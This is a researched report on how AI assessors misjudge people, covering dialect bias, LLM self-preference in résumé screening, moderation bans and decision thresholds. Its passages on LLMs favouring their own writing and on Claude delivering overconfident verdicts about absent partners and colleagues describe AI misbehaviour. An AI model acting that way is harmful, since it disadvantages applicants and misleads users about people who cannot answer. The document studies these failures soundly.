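In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026), three models rated the same 2,019 pairs of tweets on 12 traits. When the models saw one tweet at a time, they rated the standard version above the dialect version on nearly every trait, often by a small margin. When they saw both versions together, the gap usually widened. In DeepSeek-V3 it grew by about half on average. The gap did not consistently widen in other versions of Llama. This matters to employers who ask an LLM to rank applicants, since ranking puts them side by side. However, the largest gaps were in ratings of how articulate or sophisticated a tweet was, so the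 models may have been rating the formality of the text as much as its author.

The problem also occurs with German dialects. In *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects*, Bui, Holtermann and colleagues (2025) gave ten models, including GPT-5 Mini, passages in standard German and in one of seven dialects. The models had to send, for instance, one writer to a stall hiring psychiatrists and the other to a stall hiring farmworkers. All ten tended to follow the stereotypes about dialect speakers. But a forced choice can exaggerate this tendency, because a model with only a slight preference can make the same choice every time.

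Bui and colleagues also found that naming the dialect increased the bias, and Kondapally and colleagues found the same for two of their models in side-by-side comparisons. Both teams contrast this with Hofmann and colleagues' result. But Hofmann's team named a race rather than a dialect, and developers have probably worked harder to prevent insults about race.

### Stereotype or unfamiliar text?

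*From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (Abdullah and Orji, 2026) measured how likely ten open models were to describe a possible tenant, neighbour or roommate with various adjectives. It used 260 sentences in four versions: standard American English, African American English, Nigerian Standard English and Nigerian Pidgin. Compared with standard American English, negative adjectives were 0.18 standard deviations more likely for African American English and 0.12 more likely for Nigerian Pidgin, but 0.21 less likely for Nigerian Standard English. Nigerian nationality alone therefore cannot explain the result for Pidgin, whose low prestige probably contributes.

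Abdullah and Orji also measured how much the adjectives' probabilities changed when the sentences differed only in something trivial, such as whether the person liked red or blue. The dialect effects were only modestly larger. Some opposites also became more likely together, such as "loud" and "quiet" for a roommate who wrote in Nigerian Pidgin. For a tenant, "reliable" rose more than "unreliable". A stereotype would raise one of these words and lower the other, so part of the effect may come from how models respond to unfamiliar text. The models were indeed much worse at predicting the Pidgin and African American English sentences than the standard ones.

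African American English is rare in training data. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites research that found it in 0.007% to 0.18% of documents in major datasets, partly because automatic filters remove it disproportionately often.

Unfamiliarity doesn't explain why particular words became so much more likely. For a neighbour who wrote in Pidgin, the probability of "foreign" more than doubled. An LLM wrote the Nigerian versions and two native speakers checked them, but they may still differ from what Nigerians write. The results cover only word probabilities, so a landlord would need a separate test to learn whether these shifts affect which tenants a system recommends.

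### Playing against humans and AI systems

A system can also have false beliefs about a whole category of agents. If it believes that AI systems are perfectly rational, it will treat a payment missed by a borrower's AI agent as deliberate. Researchers have used games to look for such beliefs.

Kim (2025), in *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans*, had 28 models play a game in which the goal is to guess two-thirds of the average guess. Each model answered each of three prompts 50 times. The prompts differed only in whether they described the opponents as humans, other AI models or AI models "like you", and there were no real opponents. Twenty-one of the models guessed clearly lower against AI systems than against humans. Their median guess was 20 against humans and 0 against both kinds of AI opponent. Kim calls these models self-aware and concludes that they consider themselves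 the most rational, followed by other AI systems and then people.

The results show that the models respond to the description of their opponents, but they are weaker evidence of what the models believe. Writers on the game often say that people guess in the twenties and that perfectly rational players choose 0, so the word "AI" may have prompted the textbook answer. Kim also describes the wording inconsistently. The methods section quotes a prompt about "other AI models", but the results section describes the opponents as "advanced", a word that would itself encourage a lower guess.

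The evidence that models rank themselves above other AI systems is even weaker. In 20 of the 21 models, the average guess was lower against opponents "like you" than against other AI models, but in most of them the median was the same. Even a model that considers itself and its opponents mediocre has a reason to keep lowering its guess if it expects them to reason as it does, because it will then expect them to match any number it picks.

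Expecting people and AI systems to play differently may also be correct. A guess of 20 against people is reasonable, since the winning numbers in the two-thirds experiments described earlier ranged from about 13 to 25. *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior Between Humans and LLMs* (2026) compares people and LLMs in repeated rock-paper-scissors and warns that theories designed for people may miss how LLMs behave.

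Treating all AI systems as equally rational would be a mistake. In Kim's experiment, the median guess was 50 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 33 for Claude 3 Haiku, regardless of opponent. A model that guessed 0 against these two would lose, because the target, two-thirds of the average guess, would be about 18, which is closer to 33 than to 0.

Games that reward cooperation are also hard to interpret. *The AI in the Mirror* (2025) studies whether LLMs recognise themselves in a repeated public goods game, where players decide how much to contribute to a shared pot. A model might give more when playing with copies of itself because it trusts them, or because it reasons that they will do whatever it does. As in the guess-the-number game, asking the model only to predict how a named system will play would separate its beliefs from its strategy.

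### A preference for AI-written text

Many people now use LLMs to write job applications, so an assessor may respond to the program that wrote a text as well as to the person it describes. In *AI–AI Bias* (2025), Laurito and colleagues had LLMs choose between consumer products, academic papers and films based on descriptions written by people or by LLMs. The LLMs tended to choose options described by LLMs. A small group of human raters had a weaker preference for these descriptions, which suggests that better writing doesn't fully explain the LLMs' preference.

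*AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025) reports that LLMs preferred résumés they had written to those written by people or other models, even with controls for content quality. In the paper's hiring simulations, which covered 24 occupations, applicants who used the same LLM as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified applicants who wrote their own résumés. If 10 in 100 applicants who wrote their own were shortlisted, 12 to 16 in 100 of those who used the employer's LLM would be.

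Not every LLM favors its own writing. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) had 20 models answer 100 everyday requests, such as how to clean a showerhead. Two other LLMs scored the answers out of 10, and the researchers treated answers within 0.25 points of each other as equally good. Each model then chose between its own answers and equally good ones from other models. It saw each pair in both orders, and a choice counted only if the model made it both times.

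Some models are less consistent than others, so Yang and colleagues also measured how often each model chose a designated answer when it had written neither. They subtracted this baseline from how often the model chose its own answer.

| Model | Chose its own answer | Baseline | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-Flash-Chat | 74.1% | 43.4% | 30.7 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 56.8% | 41.6% | 15.2 |
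| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 39.5% | 37.1% | 2.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.3% | 42.2% | −22.9 |

Eight models favored their own answers, nine favored other models' answers, and three showed no clear preference. An employer therefore has to test the particular model it uses. The study compared LLMs only with one another, so it does not show how any of them would treat a résumé written by a person.

### Separating preference from quality

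Subtracting the baseline probably does not remove a model's general preferences for style or length, although Yang and colleagues say it does. Their baseline covers each pair twice, with each answer as the designated one in turn, so a preference for long answers raises the count once and lowers it once. A model that prefers long answers and writes them would still appear to favor its own answers. The baseline does correct for models whose choices change with the order of the answers.

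An applicant loses the interview whether the LLM recognises its own writing or simply favours that style. But the employer needs to know whether the preferred résumé was better, and each control helps answer a different part of that question.

| Control | What it rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| People rate the texts without knowing who wrote them | If they see no difference, that the chosen text was better for human readers | Whether the LLM noticed a real difference that people missed |
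| LLMs give both texts nearly equal scores | A large difference in quality, as those LLMs see it | Whether the scoring LLMs share the same taste in style |
| Every version of a résumé contains the same facts | A difference in the applicant's stated qualifications | Whether one version was clearer |
| The text stays the same and only the stated author changes | Any difference between the texts | Whether the LLM recognises AI-written text without a label |

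Equal LLM scores are a poor control for quality when comparing a person's text with an AI's, because the scoring LLMs may prefer AI-written text. Yang and colleagues checked their scores against human judgement. On deliberately difficult cases, three experts agreed with the scores 79.8% of the time about whether two answers were equally good, but an LLM had written all of those answers, so this check did not cover human-written text.

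In *Inside the Unfair Judge*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) used the strictest of these controls. They had seven LLMs score answers to questions from nine benchmarks, keeping each answer identical but adding a label, such as "GPT-4" or "GPT-2", or a note that the author belonged to an admired or disliked social group. Across the cues they tested, including other reviewers' opinions, negative ones lowered scores more than positive ones raised them. A label saying that an applicant used AI could therefore lower her score even if the LLM prefers AI-written text when the text is unlabeled.

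For most jobs, such as accounting, two résumés that state the same facts about an applicant should lead to the same estimate of her skill, even if one is better written. Writing quality is relevant to a job as an editor, but a résumé that an LLM wrote is weak evidence of how well the applicant writes.

### Changing only the group or the author

An auditor can test for dialect effects by having native speakers of a dialect rewrite the personal statements from 200 real applications in that dialect. Other native speakers should confirm that the meaning is the same. As in the matched cases for intentions, the auditor also needs a harmless change for comparison, which here is a second version in standard English with slightly different wording.

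Suppose the second standard version changes 10 of the 200 decisions, five in each direction, while the dialect version changes 30, with 26 applicants losing an interview and four gaining one. The extra changes and their direction are strong evidence that the dialect affects the decisions. If the employer uses the LLM to rank people, the auditor should run the test with one application at a time and again with both versions side by side, in both orders.

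She should examine strong and weak applicants separately. Suppose she adds "no degree" to equal numbers of strong and weak files. If the system assumes too narrow a range of scores for applicants without degrees, it may lower the strong files' ratings and raise the weak files' ratings, leaving the average unchanged. She can also ask the LLM to predict the scores of the best and worst tenth of applicants without degrees, and compare its predictions with the employer's records.

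To test whether an employer's LLM scores résumés differently depending on who wrote them, the auditor prepares three versions of each résumé with the same facts: one in the applicant's own words, one written by the employer's LLM, and one written by a different LLM. Recruiters who don't know the source of each version check the facts and rate its clarity. If the employer's LLM scores its own version higher than others that recruiters find equally clear, the applicant's choice of software is affecting her chances. The auditor then changes only the line saying who wrote a version, to test whether the label itself affects the score.

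An LLM should sometimes explain the same mistake differently depending on whether a human or an AI system made it. Suppose the auditor gives an LLM two versions of a loan file, one in which the borrower missed a payment and one in which her AI agent did. The LLM's explanations should differ, because the agent may have misread the date or lacked permission to pay, while the borrower may have forgotten. The lender can compare the explanations with what it learned from past cases. If it has no past cases involving agents, it should ask the borrower what she told her agent to do.

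## Following an error through to the decision

A system can misjudge an applicant without affecting whether she gets an interview. The effect depends on the size of the error, whether the system makes the same error about everyone, and how the employer turns estimates into decisions.

### Thresholds and rankings

An employer can interview every applicant who reaches a threshold, or a fixed number of the highest-ranked applicants. The table uses invented estimates of five applicants' skill. In one faulty version, the system rates everyone 5 points too low. In the other, it underrates only B, by 10 points, perhaps because she writes in a dialect.

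| Applicant | Correct estimate | Everyone 5 points too low | Only B 10 points too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 72 | 67 | 72 |
| B | 66 | 61 | 56 |
| C | 61 | 56 | 61 |
| D | 58 | 53 | 58 |
| E | 50 | 45 | 50 |
| Interviews with a threshold of 60 | A, B, C | A, B | A, C |
| Interviews for the top three | A, B, C | A, B, C | A, C, D |

With the uniform error, C loses an interview if the employer uses a threshold, but nothing changes if the employer ranks the applicants. With the error about B, she loses her interview either way, and under ranking D takes her place. Across the five applicants, the average error is 5 points in the first faulty version and 2 in the second. An auditor who looked only at the average would therefore prefer the second version, even though it is the one that changes the ranking.

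A uniform error changes more decisions when more people are close to the threshold. Suppose the correct estimates for 1,000 applicants follow a bell curve with an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 10. If the threshold for an interview is 60, then 159 applicants should get one, but only 67 do if the system rates everyone 5 points too low. With a threshold of 50, the same error reduces the number from 500 to 309.

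An employer that lowers its threshold whenever too few people pass is in effect ranking applicants, so an error that is the same for everyone does little harm. But if the employer merges lists from two versions of a system and only one version rates people too low, the applicants that version assessed will drop down the merged list.

### Suspending everyone who leaked a list

The earlier example of leaked customer lists shows how much harm one wrong number can do when a decision depends on a threshold. With the same probabilities and 100,000 employees, 5,850 would leak a list, and 4,950 of those would be honest. Suppose their employers suspend anyone whose probability of malice is above 50%. A system with the correct accident rate estimates that probability at 15% for each of the 5,850, so it flags none of them. A system that assumes accidents are a tenth as common estimates it at 65% and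 flags them all, including the 4,950 honest employees.

The correct system also misses all 900 malicious employees who leaked a list. No threshold would help, because the system has the same evidence about all 5,850 people and so gives them the same probability. On this evidence, an employer can only act against all of them or none.

Which is better depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. If acting against a malicious employee does no harm, acting is worthwhile when:

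probability of malice > harm of acting against an honest employee ÷ (that harm + harm of missing a malicious one)

Using a 50% threshold means treating missing a malicious employee and suspending an honest one as equally bad. Among employees who leaked a list, 5.5 are honest for every malicious one, so suspending them all makes sense only if missing a malicious employee is more than 5.5 times as bad as suspending an honest one.

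An employer should use different thresholds for different actions, since checking an email log does much less harm to an honest employee than dismissing her. The thresholds below are only examples.

| Action after one leak | Threshold | Correct system (15%) | Mistaken system (65%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check how the email was addressed | 5% | All 5,850 | All 5,850 |
| Suspend | 50% | Nobody | All 5,850 |
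| Dismiss | 95% | Nobody | Nobody |

The wrong accident rate changes the decision only if the threshold is between 15% and 65%. But a high threshold gives less protection as evidence accumulates. About 1,060 of the 100,000 employees would leak two lists for unrelated reasons, about 250 of them honest. The correct system gives these employees a 77% probability of malice, while the mistaken one gives them 99.7% and would have them all dismissed.

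For a single leak, the correct probability of malice, 15%, is too low to justify punishment, but it is 15 times the base rate, which is a good reason to look further. Suppose a check of the email logs clears nine in ten of the honest employees and wrongly clears one in ten of the malicious ones. That leaves 495 honest and 810 malicious employees, so 62% of those remaining are malicious. The employer has cleared 4,455 honest people without suspending anyone.

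If investigators have time for only 500 cases, the wrong accident rate does no harm as long as the true rate is the same for everyone, because both systems rank everyone who leaked a list equally. But accident rates probably differ between jobs. Suppose 10% of honest salespeople leak a list by accident, compared with 1% of honest accountants. After one leak, the correct probability of malice is 8% for a salesperson and 48% for an accountant. A system that assumes an accident rate of 5% for both gives each of them a probability of 15%.

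Suppose the salesperson has also complained about her pay, and that such complaints are twice as common among malicious leakers as among honest ones. The system raises her probability to 27% and tells investigators to start with her. The correct figure is 15%, still far below the accountant's 48%.

### No outcomes for rejected people

An employer or lender often can't fully check for such errors by comparing the system's assessments with what people later do, because the decision determines whose later behaviour anyone sees. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, and *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) credits Lakkaraju and colleagues with formalising it for machine learning in 2017. Medical researchers had long studied a related problem, verification bias, which arises when doctors give only some patients the definitive test for a disease. *From Biased Selective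 Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists examples of selective labels in hiring, student placement, credit and content moderation.

Suppose a lender approves 700 of 1,000 applicants because its system gives each of them a 95% chance of repaying. Of those, 665 repay, so the system looks perfectly calibrated. It gave the other 300 a 50% chance, but 80% of them would have repaid. The lender sees the 35 defaults among the people it approved, but never learns that 240 of the people it rejected would have repaid. A model trained on such data may do well on the people whose outcomes are known and fail on the full population, according to *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023).

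Sometimes the missing outcome exists and someone could still find it. An untested patient either has a disease or doesn't, and a test could show which, but a borrower who never gets a loan has no repayment record. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) covers both situations and points out that a fairness check limited to accepted people misses any disparity among the rejected. A lender can compare two groups' approval rates without repayment data, but it can't tell whether reliable borrowers in both groups had the same chance of approval, because it doesn't know which rejected applicants were reliable.

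The same gap makes it hard to test a replacement for a faulty system. *Hiring as Exploration* (2024) studied résumé-screening algorithms using a firm's records. These contained demographic details for all applicants, but offer and hiring outcomes only for those the firm had interviewed. If an algorithm picked someone the firm had not interviewed, the records could not show how her interview would have gone.

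Excessive suspicion probably lasts longer than excessive trust because the outcomes that would reveal it are missing. A lender that trusts applicants too much can correct its model when they default, but if it rejects people who would have repaid, it gets no evidence that it was wrong.

Differences between decision-makers can supply some of the missing outcomes. If two loan officers receive similar applicants and one is more lenient, the borrowers only the lenient officer would approve show how some of the applicants the strict officer rejects would have done. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data* builds on this idea but calls the assumptions needed to calculate the exact error rate "overly strong". The method provides no outcomes for applicants both officers would reject. A lender that replaces all its officers with one AI system loses this source of evidence.

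### When people adapt to the assessor

People who know how a system judges them may change their behaviour in ways that make its errors harder to find. Suppose a company estimates its accident rate from the leaks that employees report themselves. If employees learn that the system treats leaks as malicious, nine in ten of those who leak a list by accident might stop reporting it. The company would then hear of only 495 of the 4,950 accidents in the earlier example. This matches the number predicted by the system's mistaken accident rate, so the company's records would appear to confirm that rate.

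A record can also become less informative when people adapt to how it is assessed. Xu, Li and Jiang's simulations suggest that an employer's LLM favors résumés it wrote itself. Applicants who discover this have a reason to use the same LLM, and the employer then learns less from their résumés about how well they write. Applicants who don't know about the bias, or can't afford the software, fall behind for a reason unrelated to the job.

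### Verdicts on people who are not there

Many people also ask chatbots to judge a partner, a relative or a colleague. That person usually doesn't know about the conversation and can't correct the account. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for such judgements in 1,499,397 randomly sampled consumer conversations with Anthropic's Claude models from between 12 and 19 December 2025.

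A small Claude model filtered out clearly irrelevant conversations, such as technical questions, leaving 110,233. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated each one from "none" to "severe" on several scales, including one for how far the user had handed moral judgements over to the assistant. On that scale, a conversation counted as moderate if, for example, the assistant had become the arbiter of right and wrong, and as severe if the user systematically relied on it for moral judgements. To protect privacy, the researchers read summaries of groups of similar conversations instead of individual conversations.

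On this scale, 7,883 conversations, about 1 in 190, were moderate or severe. According to Anthropic's summary of the study, about 1 in 2,100 were severe. Judging character was the most common way the assistant took over the user's moral judgement, and it most often judged people in the user's life. It called partners "manipulative" or "narcissistic" and colleagues "toxic", and sometimes divided the blame for a conflict into percentages. Users nearly always asked for these verdicts and rarely disputed them.

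The rate of 1 in 190 also includes judgements of the user's own conduct, and Sharma and colleagues give no separate figure for judgements of absent people. The rate is also approximate. In a test on 50 conversations, Opus 4.5 gave the same rating as a person 74% of the time and was within one level 96% of the time, but a difference of one level can decide whether a conversation counts. About 21,000 conversations were mild on this scale, and mistakenly rating a tenth of them as moderate would add about 2,100 to the total.

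Another scale measured whether the assistant could give users false beliefs about the facts. The most common subject was what someone else was thinking or feeling. In one group of conversations, the assistant treated glances, emoji and the timing of text messages as proof that someone was in love with the user, and it often attached a percentage. Each of these signs has several possible explanations, and the assistant had heard about them only from users who hoped the explanation was love.

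Sharma and colleagues did not check whether the verdicts were true. Some of the partners may well have been abusive, and a warning may have helped some users. The problem with the verdicts is that the assistant was far more certain than it could justifiably be from one side's account.

The effect on the absent people is also uncertain. Summaries of the conversations describe users who ended relationships or resigned because of what the assistant said, but the researchers' separate search found no users who had made value judgements at odds with their own values. The search could detect a case only if the user recognised the harm in the same conversation, and someone who cuts off a friend may never learn that the friend was innocent. As with the lender, the decision prevents the user from seeing the evidence that would correct it.

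In a separate sample of conversations that users had rated, those scored moderate or severe on this scale got a higher share of thumbs-up than average. People who leave ratings may not be typical users, and they rated whole conversations rather than particular verdicts. Still, a developer that trains an assistant on such ratings could end up rewarding overconfident judgements of people who took no part in the conversation.

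### Account bans with known and unknown causes

The messaging platform Discord wrongly banned about 8,400 accounts between May and early July 2026. Windows Central's *We've unbanned everyone affected by this bug* reports Discord's explanation that its software compares uploaded images with known harmful material and sometimes finds false matches. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1585* lists chessboards, spreadsheets and game images among the harmless uploads the software flagged. Discord meant to pause a user's uploads while an employee reviewed the image, but a bug banned the account instead. The news site GMX quotes Discord as saying that the bans stayed in place even after staff had "reviewed and cleared those accounts".

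The image-matching software made false matches, and the bug then turned a request for review into a punishment, so the bans did not come from a wrong model of people. Discord has described the software as a content hash rather than an AI classifier, according to PhotographyTalk's *Discord Wrongly Banned 8,200 Users Over Grid Images*. A hash reduces an image to a short code that a computer can compare with others. Better assumptions about why people upload chessboards would not have prevented the bans. Human reviewers reached correct verdicts, but those verdicts did not lift the bans.

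The explanation comes from Discord itself, and according to Windows Central, other users attached a comment to Discord's post disputing its claim to have restored every account. The bans had continued for about two months before roughly 200 in one weekend drew public attention. The banned users knew they had posted something harmless, whereas a rejected job applicant seldom has such clear evidence that the system was wrong.

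The cause of mistaken bans at Meta is not public. *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company's AI moderation deletes accounts by mistake and that often the only way to appeal is through more AI. *Even Meta's Oversight Board thinks its rules for banning accounts are baffling* (Bell, 2026) reports that the board, which reviews Meta's moderation, has "due process concerns" about account bans. The mistakes could come from a wrong model of users' intentions, from false matches like Discord's, or from something else. Without knowing which, nobody outside Meta can say whether a better model of people would help.

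The Universal Credit case is different from both, because the cause is known and was a wrong assumption about when people's wages arrive.

### Legal duties

In the EU, the GDPR already sets conditions on automated decisions, which can include a credit score, as in OQ's case. Where the law allows such a decision, the person can usually ask for a human review and contest the result. The reviewer therefore needs the power to change the decision, which Discord's reviewers in effect lacked.

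The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, such as risk management, record-keeping and human oversight, but most of these do not apply yet because *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them. According to the National Law Review, the rules for stand-alone systems in areas such as employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement will apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. Garrigues, a law firm, gives 2 August 2028 as the date for AI in products already covered by EU safety rules.

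The Act can also apply to an employer or developer outside the EU if people use its system's output in the EU, as Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. A firm outside the EU that scores applicants for a job in Germany should therefore prepare for the December 2027 date and also check the law where it is based.

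## Correcting the errors and deciding when not to use the assessment

The easiest repair is to replace a wrong number, such as the accident rate in the example of the leaked customer lists. An auditor should try this first, but it works only when the error is in a figure that somebody has measured. If the system misjudges how people behave more generally, its developer has to change the model itself.

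### Fitting the model to what people do

Developers can address an LLM's tendency to overrate people's rationality by tuning it on records of human choices. In *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, Oh and Gobet (2026) tuned 14 models on 10.7 million choices that more than 60,000 people made in 160 psychological experiments. They started from base models because Binz and colleagues had found that post-training makes LLMs less like people.

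Tuning greatly improved the models' predictions about new people in familiar experiments. The probability that the smallest Qwen model gave to a person's actual choice rose from about 48% to about 59% (geometric means), while a tuned model 23 times as large reached only 60%. All 14 tuned models beat the best untuned one in the familiar experiments, but only three did in 18 new experiments. This was a hard test for the smallest models, because the best untuned model had 14 billion parameters. Even so, a lender should not assume that tuning on laboratory gambles improves predictions about loan repayments.

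Oh and Gobet tested whether such models merely continue the pattern of a person's earlier choices, as critics had suspected. They hid the content of the tasks and the feedback but left the earlier choices visible. The models lost about three-quarters of their gains from tuning, so they had been using the hidden information.

Most of these records cover each person in only one experiment, so the models learn about people in general. For *Cross-Centaur*, Asano, Suganuma and colleagues (2026) had 601 people complete several tasks each and trained a model to predict a person's choices in one task from their choices in another. In tasks about risk and delay, the model assigned the actual choice a probability of about 45% when given the person's own record, 42% with a stranger's and 41% with none, so the record did contain information about the individual, but not much.

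On tasks left out of its training, the model beat one tuned only on general data in 9 of 12 cases, mostly by small margins. In one learning task, it predicted a narrower range of performance than people showed. The same kind of error kept the best applicant from getting the job in the earlier hiring example. Asano and colleagues advise against letting such models replace human judgement in consequential settings.

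A model that fits the data well may still not explain a person's behaviour. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that Centaur, an earlier model tuned on the same 160 experiments, predicts behaviour without proposing any mental process that produces it. This is a problem for a lender who needs to know why a borrower missed a payment.

### Learning people's biases from data

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to recover people's values without deciding in advance how they err. Their system used a neural network to learn from behaviour how a person plans. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem shows that inferring both values and planning from behaviour is impossible without further assumptions, so Shah and colleagues assumed that a person plans in the same way in similar tasks. In separate versions, they also assumed either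 that the system knows what the person wanted in some of the tasks or that the person is close to rational.

They tested the system on simulated people moving through small mazes with rewards in them. Some planned perfectly, while others were short-sighted, gave in to temptation, or misjudged the risk of slipping. Half of them also chose with some randomness. The table shows how much of the possible reward the system could earn for them by acting on the values it had inferred.

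| How the system modelled the person | Average share of the possible reward |
|---|---|
| Assumed perfect planning | 67.0% |
| Assumed noisy rationality | 79.7% |
| Learned the planner from tasks where it knew the rewards | 89.5% |
| Learned planner and values together, starting from a rational planner | 86.4% |
| Learned planner and values together, with no such start | 2.6% |

The version in the last row predicted behaviour best. For people who planned perfectly, it predicted 72% of their moves in new mazes, compared with 64% for the version that started from a rational planner. Its inferred values were almost worthless, yet an auditor who compared the two versions on predictive accuracy would have chosen it.

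Learning people's biases also has a drawback, because a neural network plans only approximately. When the simulated people planned perfectly, an exact planner that assumed perfect planning earned 98.1% of the reward, while the learned planners earned about 87%. But when people chose noisily, the exact planner earned only 8.7%, and the learned planners about 91%. Learning the bias is therefore worthwhile when nobody knows how people err, because it guards against the larger loss.

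No one has shown that this works with real people. A bank could try it on customers who have told it what they are saving for, since it can see how they fall short of those goals. The bank would have to assume that other customers err in the same ways, and that a customer who forgets her savings plan also forgets her bills.

### Writing known biases into the model

Shah and colleagues conclude that systems will need a mixture of flexible learning and known human biases. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, show how to write such biases down. Their model allows a person to have false beliefs and to discount the future hyperbolically:

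present value = value ÷ (1 + k × delay)

If k is 1 and the delay is in days, $110 tomorrow is worth $55 today, so the person takes $100 now. A month earlier, she would have valued $100 in 30 days at $3.23 and $110 in 31 days at $3.44, so she would have planned to wait. The model includes both people who don't foresee this change of mind and people who foresee it and avoid temptation.

In one example, a woman eats at a donut shop twice and at a vegetarian café once. On her way to the café, she takes a longer route that avoids passing close to a donut shop. A model that leaves out the bias infers that she prefers donuts and treats the café trip as noise. A model that includes the bias gives a 59% probability that she prefers the café, because the detour suggests she was avoiding temptation. Of 50 people who saw the same three trips, 54% thought she preferred the café.

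The example shows that adding a bias can reverse a conclusion, but both figures are too close to even to show that the new conclusion is right. Evans and colleagues also used people's intuitions, which can be wrong, as the standard.

A system that knows about a person's bias can even learn values from it that rational behaviour wouldn't reveal. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives the example of someone choosing a path near a hole. A rational person moves away from the hole whatever prizes lie beyond it, but an overoptimistic person takes the risk and heads for the prize she values more. A system that wrongly assumed she was rational would lose this information, and could conclude that she didn't mind falling in.

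### Keeping several explanations

When an auditor can't tell which bias a person has, the system should keep every plausible explanation and report how much its answer depends on which one it assumes. Evans and colleagues did this for a walk that could reflect a preference, temptation, or a mistaken belief about which shops were open. Out of four types of explanation, their model and the human participants had the same top three.

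Suppose a company doesn't know whether 5% or 0.5% of honest employees leak lists by accident. With the earlier figures, the probability of malice after one leak is 15% if the rate is 5%, and 65% if it is 0.5%. If the company considers both rates equally likely beforehand, the combined probability is 25%, which is lower than the midpoint of 40% because a leak is more likely if accidents are common.

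The company should see the range from 15% to 65% as well as the 25% estimate. If it suspends people whose estimate is above 50%, the two rates lead to different decisions, so it needs to find out which rate is right before it suspends anyone. Counting leaks might be enough to tell, since one rate predicts about 585 leaks among 10,000 employees and the other about 140. The company checks the email log when the estimate is above 5%, so it can do that under either rate.

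This remedy fails if the true explanation is missing from the list, because the range will then look narrower than it should.

### Extra estimates and extra judges

Even if an LLM gives five estimates, they all come from the same model of people. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) gives an example in which an LLM estimated a probability at 2%. When asked for five weighted estimates instead, it gave figures that averaged 1.925%.

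Before testing, Jhang set out 45 predictions about models' biases and response formats. The tests confirmed 11, but only one of those effects was larger than the minimum Jhang had set as meaningful, and it was an increase in error. In a later experiment, asking models to attach a weight to each estimate raised three measures of error by 2.75, 2.05 and 3.88 percentage points. Having a model work through the arithmetic explicitly nearly eliminated its errors on probability puzzles. An auditor can therefore ask the model for the base rate and the likelihoods and do the calculation in ordinary software, though this won't correct a wrong accident rate.

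Getting a second opinion from another AI system helps less than one might expect. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared AI judges on 5,003 judgements of texts such as chemistry answers, learners' essays and chatbot replies. Two of the judges, Jev and Perplexity's Decider, return only probabilities for a fixed set of answers. The others were fast, inexpensive LLMs from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek.

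On the errors Jev was most confident about, 96.0% of the LLMs' verdicts repeated its wrong answer, compared with the 50.3% expected if their errors had been independent. For Decider, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%. The same companies' more expensive models repeated these errors too. Passing Jev's or Decider's least confident verdicts to an LLM raised accuracy by at most 2.7 percentage points over the best single judge, even when the researchers chose the confidence cut-off after seeing the results.

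Some of these errors may be differences in convention, since human raters often disagree about how many points an essay deserves. The judges also graded texts, not people's motives. The finding is still a good reason for an employer not to treat a second LLM's agreement as confirmation. On most of the panels with graded scales, the confidence scores were lower for wrong verdicts, so an employer could use them to decide which verdicts a person should check.

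A formula from survey statistics shows how little a larger panel adds:

effective number of judges = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here k is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), r was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth 2.18 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas the expected number for independent judges was less than one. With the same correlation, even a thousand judges would be worth fewer than 2.6 independent ones.

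*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) estimates that another panel of ten judges was equivalent to 3.51 independent ones, and reports that differences in model family, prompt style or training seed did not remove the shared errors. A useful second check has to use different information, such as an email log or the person's own account.

### Asking the person

A person may know things that no record contains, such as what she believed at the time and what other options she had. There is little evidence that asking her for this information helps an LLM assess her. *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings* (2026) tested whether LLMs predict people's choices better when they can read an earlier conversation with them. With the conversation, accuracy rose from 47% to 63% on one task about how a choice was worded. On some other tasks, accuracy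 was high with or without it. The paper did not test whether a system judges people's reasons better after asking for them.

The main weakness is that a dishonest person can give the same answer as an honest one. Suppose an employee who leaked a list says her email program filled in the wrong address. If 90% of honest employees and 60% of malicious ones would say this in her position, her answer lowers the probability of malice only from 15% to 11%.

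But the company can check her answer against the email log. Suppose the log supports this explanation for 80% of the honest employees who give it and 5% of the malicious ones. If it supports hers, the probability of malice falls below 1%. Assessors should therefore ask questions whose answers someone can check, and ask them before the decision. They should also not count silence as guilt, since some people never receive the question or are afraid to answer it.

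### Correcting a rate

Sometimes a company needs to know how common something is, rather than which people it applies to. It can then correct for a system's mistakes without repairing the system. It needs the true-positive rate, which is how often the system flags malicious cases, and the false-positive rate, which is how often it flags honest ones. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the correction, which epidemiologists have used since 1978, from a simple relationship:

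share flagged = true-positive rate × true share + false-positive rate × (1 − true share)

Solving for the true share gives:

true share = (share flagged − false-positive rate) ÷ (true-positive rate − false-positive rate)

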